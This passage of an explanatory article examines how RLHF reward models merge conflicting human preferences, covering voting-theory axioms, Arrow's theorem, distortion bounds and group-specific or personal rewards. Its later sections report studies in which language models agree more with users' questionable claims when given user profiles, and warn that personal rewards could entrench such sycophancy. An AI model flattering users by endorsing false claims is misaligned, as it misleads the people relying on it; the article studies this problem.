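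Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot would give harmful answers. Strong optimisation might also find answers whose cautious score is too high. The cautious score penalises any answer that divides people, so it could make the assistant even less likely to mention Pell Grants.

### The result depends on whom developers ask

In three datasets of human choices, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people prefer answers that agree with the user. In HH-RLHF, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

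The collections differed most when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. Preferred answers tended to agree with such claims more in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 points, but slightly less in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. If a reward model were trained on both, how much it rewarded agreement with these claims would depend on how many comparisons came from each. The prompts, instructions and models compared also differed, and a language model graded the agreement, so the gap does not measure differences between the annotators alone.

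### Conditions from voting theory

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, researchers judge voting rules by whether they meet stated conditions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these conditions to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank option a above option b if everyone prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

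Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both conditions when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A simplified version of their counterexample uses two features, formality and sourcing. Three answers score 2, 1 and 0 on formality and 1, 1 and 0 on sourcing. Sixty percent of people like both features and rank the answers in that order. The other 40% dislike formality, ignore sourcing and rank them in reverse. People split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the best fit spaces the rewards evenly, at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Formality alone produces that spacing, so sourcing gets no weight.

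Suppose a variant of the last answer is slightly less formal and slightly better sourced. The minority prefers it because it is less formal, and the majority also prefers it if they care more about sourcing than formality. Yet the reward model scores it lower than the original. In the proof by Ge and colleagues, the training data includes such variants, and the fitted model still gets the order wrong.

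Pareto optimality fails because the features are limited. If every answer could have any score, the Borda count would respect unanimous preferences, though it could still contradict majorities, as it does with the colours. Real reward models have thousands of features, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, so nobody knows how often such failures occur. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a conflicting result, a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

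Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both conditions. It scores each answer by how many other answers it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time placing the highest-scoring answer that the features allow, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. The rule requires knowing the majority's choice on every pair, which would take far more labels than most data sets contain. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives another construction, based on linear programming, that meets both conditions.

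Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is often cited as proof that this project must fail. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can simultaneously work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two options, and avoid letting one person dictate the result. Abhilash Mishra applies this theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023).

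Arrow's theorem implies that any reward learned from rankings alone breaks at least one of these conditions for some population. The Borda count breaks the third, which is why green matters in the colour example. But the theorem doesn't show that every rule is equally bad, or that a particular group disagrees in a way that causes trouble. It also applies only to rules that use rankings alone and produce one ranking for everyone. Developers could instead measure how strong people's preferences are or give different people different answers.

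### How much welfare a merged reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, estimate how far a policy can fall short of the best average welfare. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may achieve only half of what was possible. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses a over b with probability σ(k · (u(a) − u(b))), where k measures how sharply people choose. (The paper calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

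Inconsistent choices help because they reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose each person in the example with A and B chooses A with a probability equal to the logistic function of their gain or loss. The majority then chooses A 73% of the time and the minority 5% of the time. A wins only 46% of comparisons, so B correctly gets the higher reward. If everyone's choices are twice as sensitive to the gain or loss, A wins 53% of comparisons and again gets the higher reward.

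When each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 1.3 at k = 2 and 2.5 at k = 5. To see why, suppose that 9.2% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. At k = 5, every comparison splits evenly, so the data look like coin tosses and no method can find the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.092, compared with 0.036 for the others.

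RLHF without a KL penalty does worse than this minimum, but *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the distortion of the Borda count is at most twice the minimum. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion of RLHF with a limit on KL divergence grows exponentially with k. In these cases, annotators mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, that the reference policy almost never gives. Answer a has much higher average utility than b, but a small minority loves b. As a result, b beats c slightly more often than a does and gets a higher reward than a. The KL limit keeps the policy away from c, so it chooses between a and b and picks b for its higher reward.

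This is a transfer problem as well as a voting problem, because the answers being compared differ from those the policy gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, studies RLHF with clipped rewards and calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle.

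Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the KL limit. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit would beat on average in people's comparisons, without fitting a reward. In the colour example, it would always answer blue. But with only two answers it follows the majority, so it would choose A in the original example if everyone always picked the answer they preferred. All of these guarantees concern the worst case for a single prompt and depend on the assumed choice model. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without assumptions about utilities, no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion.

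### What the alternatives would do

The table shows the results of applying several approaches to the example with A and B, assuming that people always pick the answer they prefer and that optimisation is strong. Welfare is relative to giving everyone B.

| Approach | Answers given | Average welfare | Worse-off group | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward or Nash learning | A | −0.6 | −3 | Comparisons |
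| A random person's favourite | A 60% of the time | −0.36 | −1.8 | People's favourites |
| Highest average welfare | B | 0 | 0 | Strength of preferences |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B | 0 | 0 | Groups and strength of preferences |
| Separate answers for each group | A to the 60%, B to the 40% | +0.6 | 0 | Each user's group |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) protects the worst-off group by maximising the lowest reward that any group receives. In a small experiment, the majority wanted text with positive sentiment and the minority wanted short text, and the trained model satisfied both. Because a text can be both positive and short, the experiment did not test a conflict in which one group has to lose.

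This approach ignores how large each group is. If only 1% of people lost 3 from A and the other 99% gained 1, A would raise average welfare by 0.96, but the method would still select B. Developers also can't tell from comparisons alone which group is worst off, because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

### Answers for different groups

Groups that want different answers don't have to be given the same one. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm that learns a mix of answers for each of several overlapping groups. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted combination of their mixes, and each comparison updates every group the user belongs to. The algorithm matches the lowest worst-case distortion for every group at once.

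They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, plus one group containing everyone. They turned each training participant's ratings into a single simulated comparison and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. In the group with the worst result, distortion (lower is better) averaged 1.08 with the group-based method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group under Nash learning would have done better with a random choice. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups.

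This is one of the few experiments that use real disagreement, but it is far from a test of reward models. Brodkey and colleagues did not train a language model or compare their method with RLHF, and they chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. Reaching a given error for a group that makes up 1% of users also takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as it does for a group that includes everyone. The system must also know which groups each user belongs to, and people may not want to reveal that.

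### Personal rewards and sycophancy

Training a separate reward model for each user would avoid merging different people's preferences, but it would need much more data from each user. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and few users would provide that many. Pooling data from similar users would help, but it would still merge their preferences to some extent.

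Personal rewards could also make sycophancy worse. A shared reward model can learn to favour answers that agree with an opinion the user states in the prompt. A personal one could learn the user's opinions from past choices and favour answers that confirm them even when the prompt doesn't mention them. If someone consistently picks answers that wrongly blame vaccines for an illness, a reward model that fits those choices perfectly will reward the same error next time.

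Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this concern. They gave 14 language models messages that invited agreement with a questionable claim, with or without a profile of the user in the prompt. Including the user's profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. But the users were synthetic, and the experiment personalised the prompt rather than the reward, so training on personal rewards might have a larger or smaller effect.

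*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement with users, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout. It argues that models can personalise answers without being sycophantic. A developer could use personal rewards for length, tone and technical level, and a shared reward for factual accuracy. That would reduce the risk of sycophancy, but someone would have to decide which questions are matters of taste.

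### Choosing the rule openly

Developers could instead choose a voting rule deliberately and publish it. *Jackpot!* proposes maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size. Giving a randomly chosen person's favourite answer has a similar effect and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but the same question then gets different answers by chance, and a dangerous answer favoured by 2% of people is given 2% of the time.

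Choosing a rule openly lets people object to it, but doesn't supply information that the comparisons lack. Under any of these three rules, developers couldn't learn from people's choices that the minority loses 3 and the majority gains only 1. They would have to ask people how much an answer matters to them, and people could exaggerate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labels often come from contractors who don't represent the public. A better voting rule would count those contractors' votes more fairly, but it wouldn't include low-income students who never rated an answer about Pell Grants.
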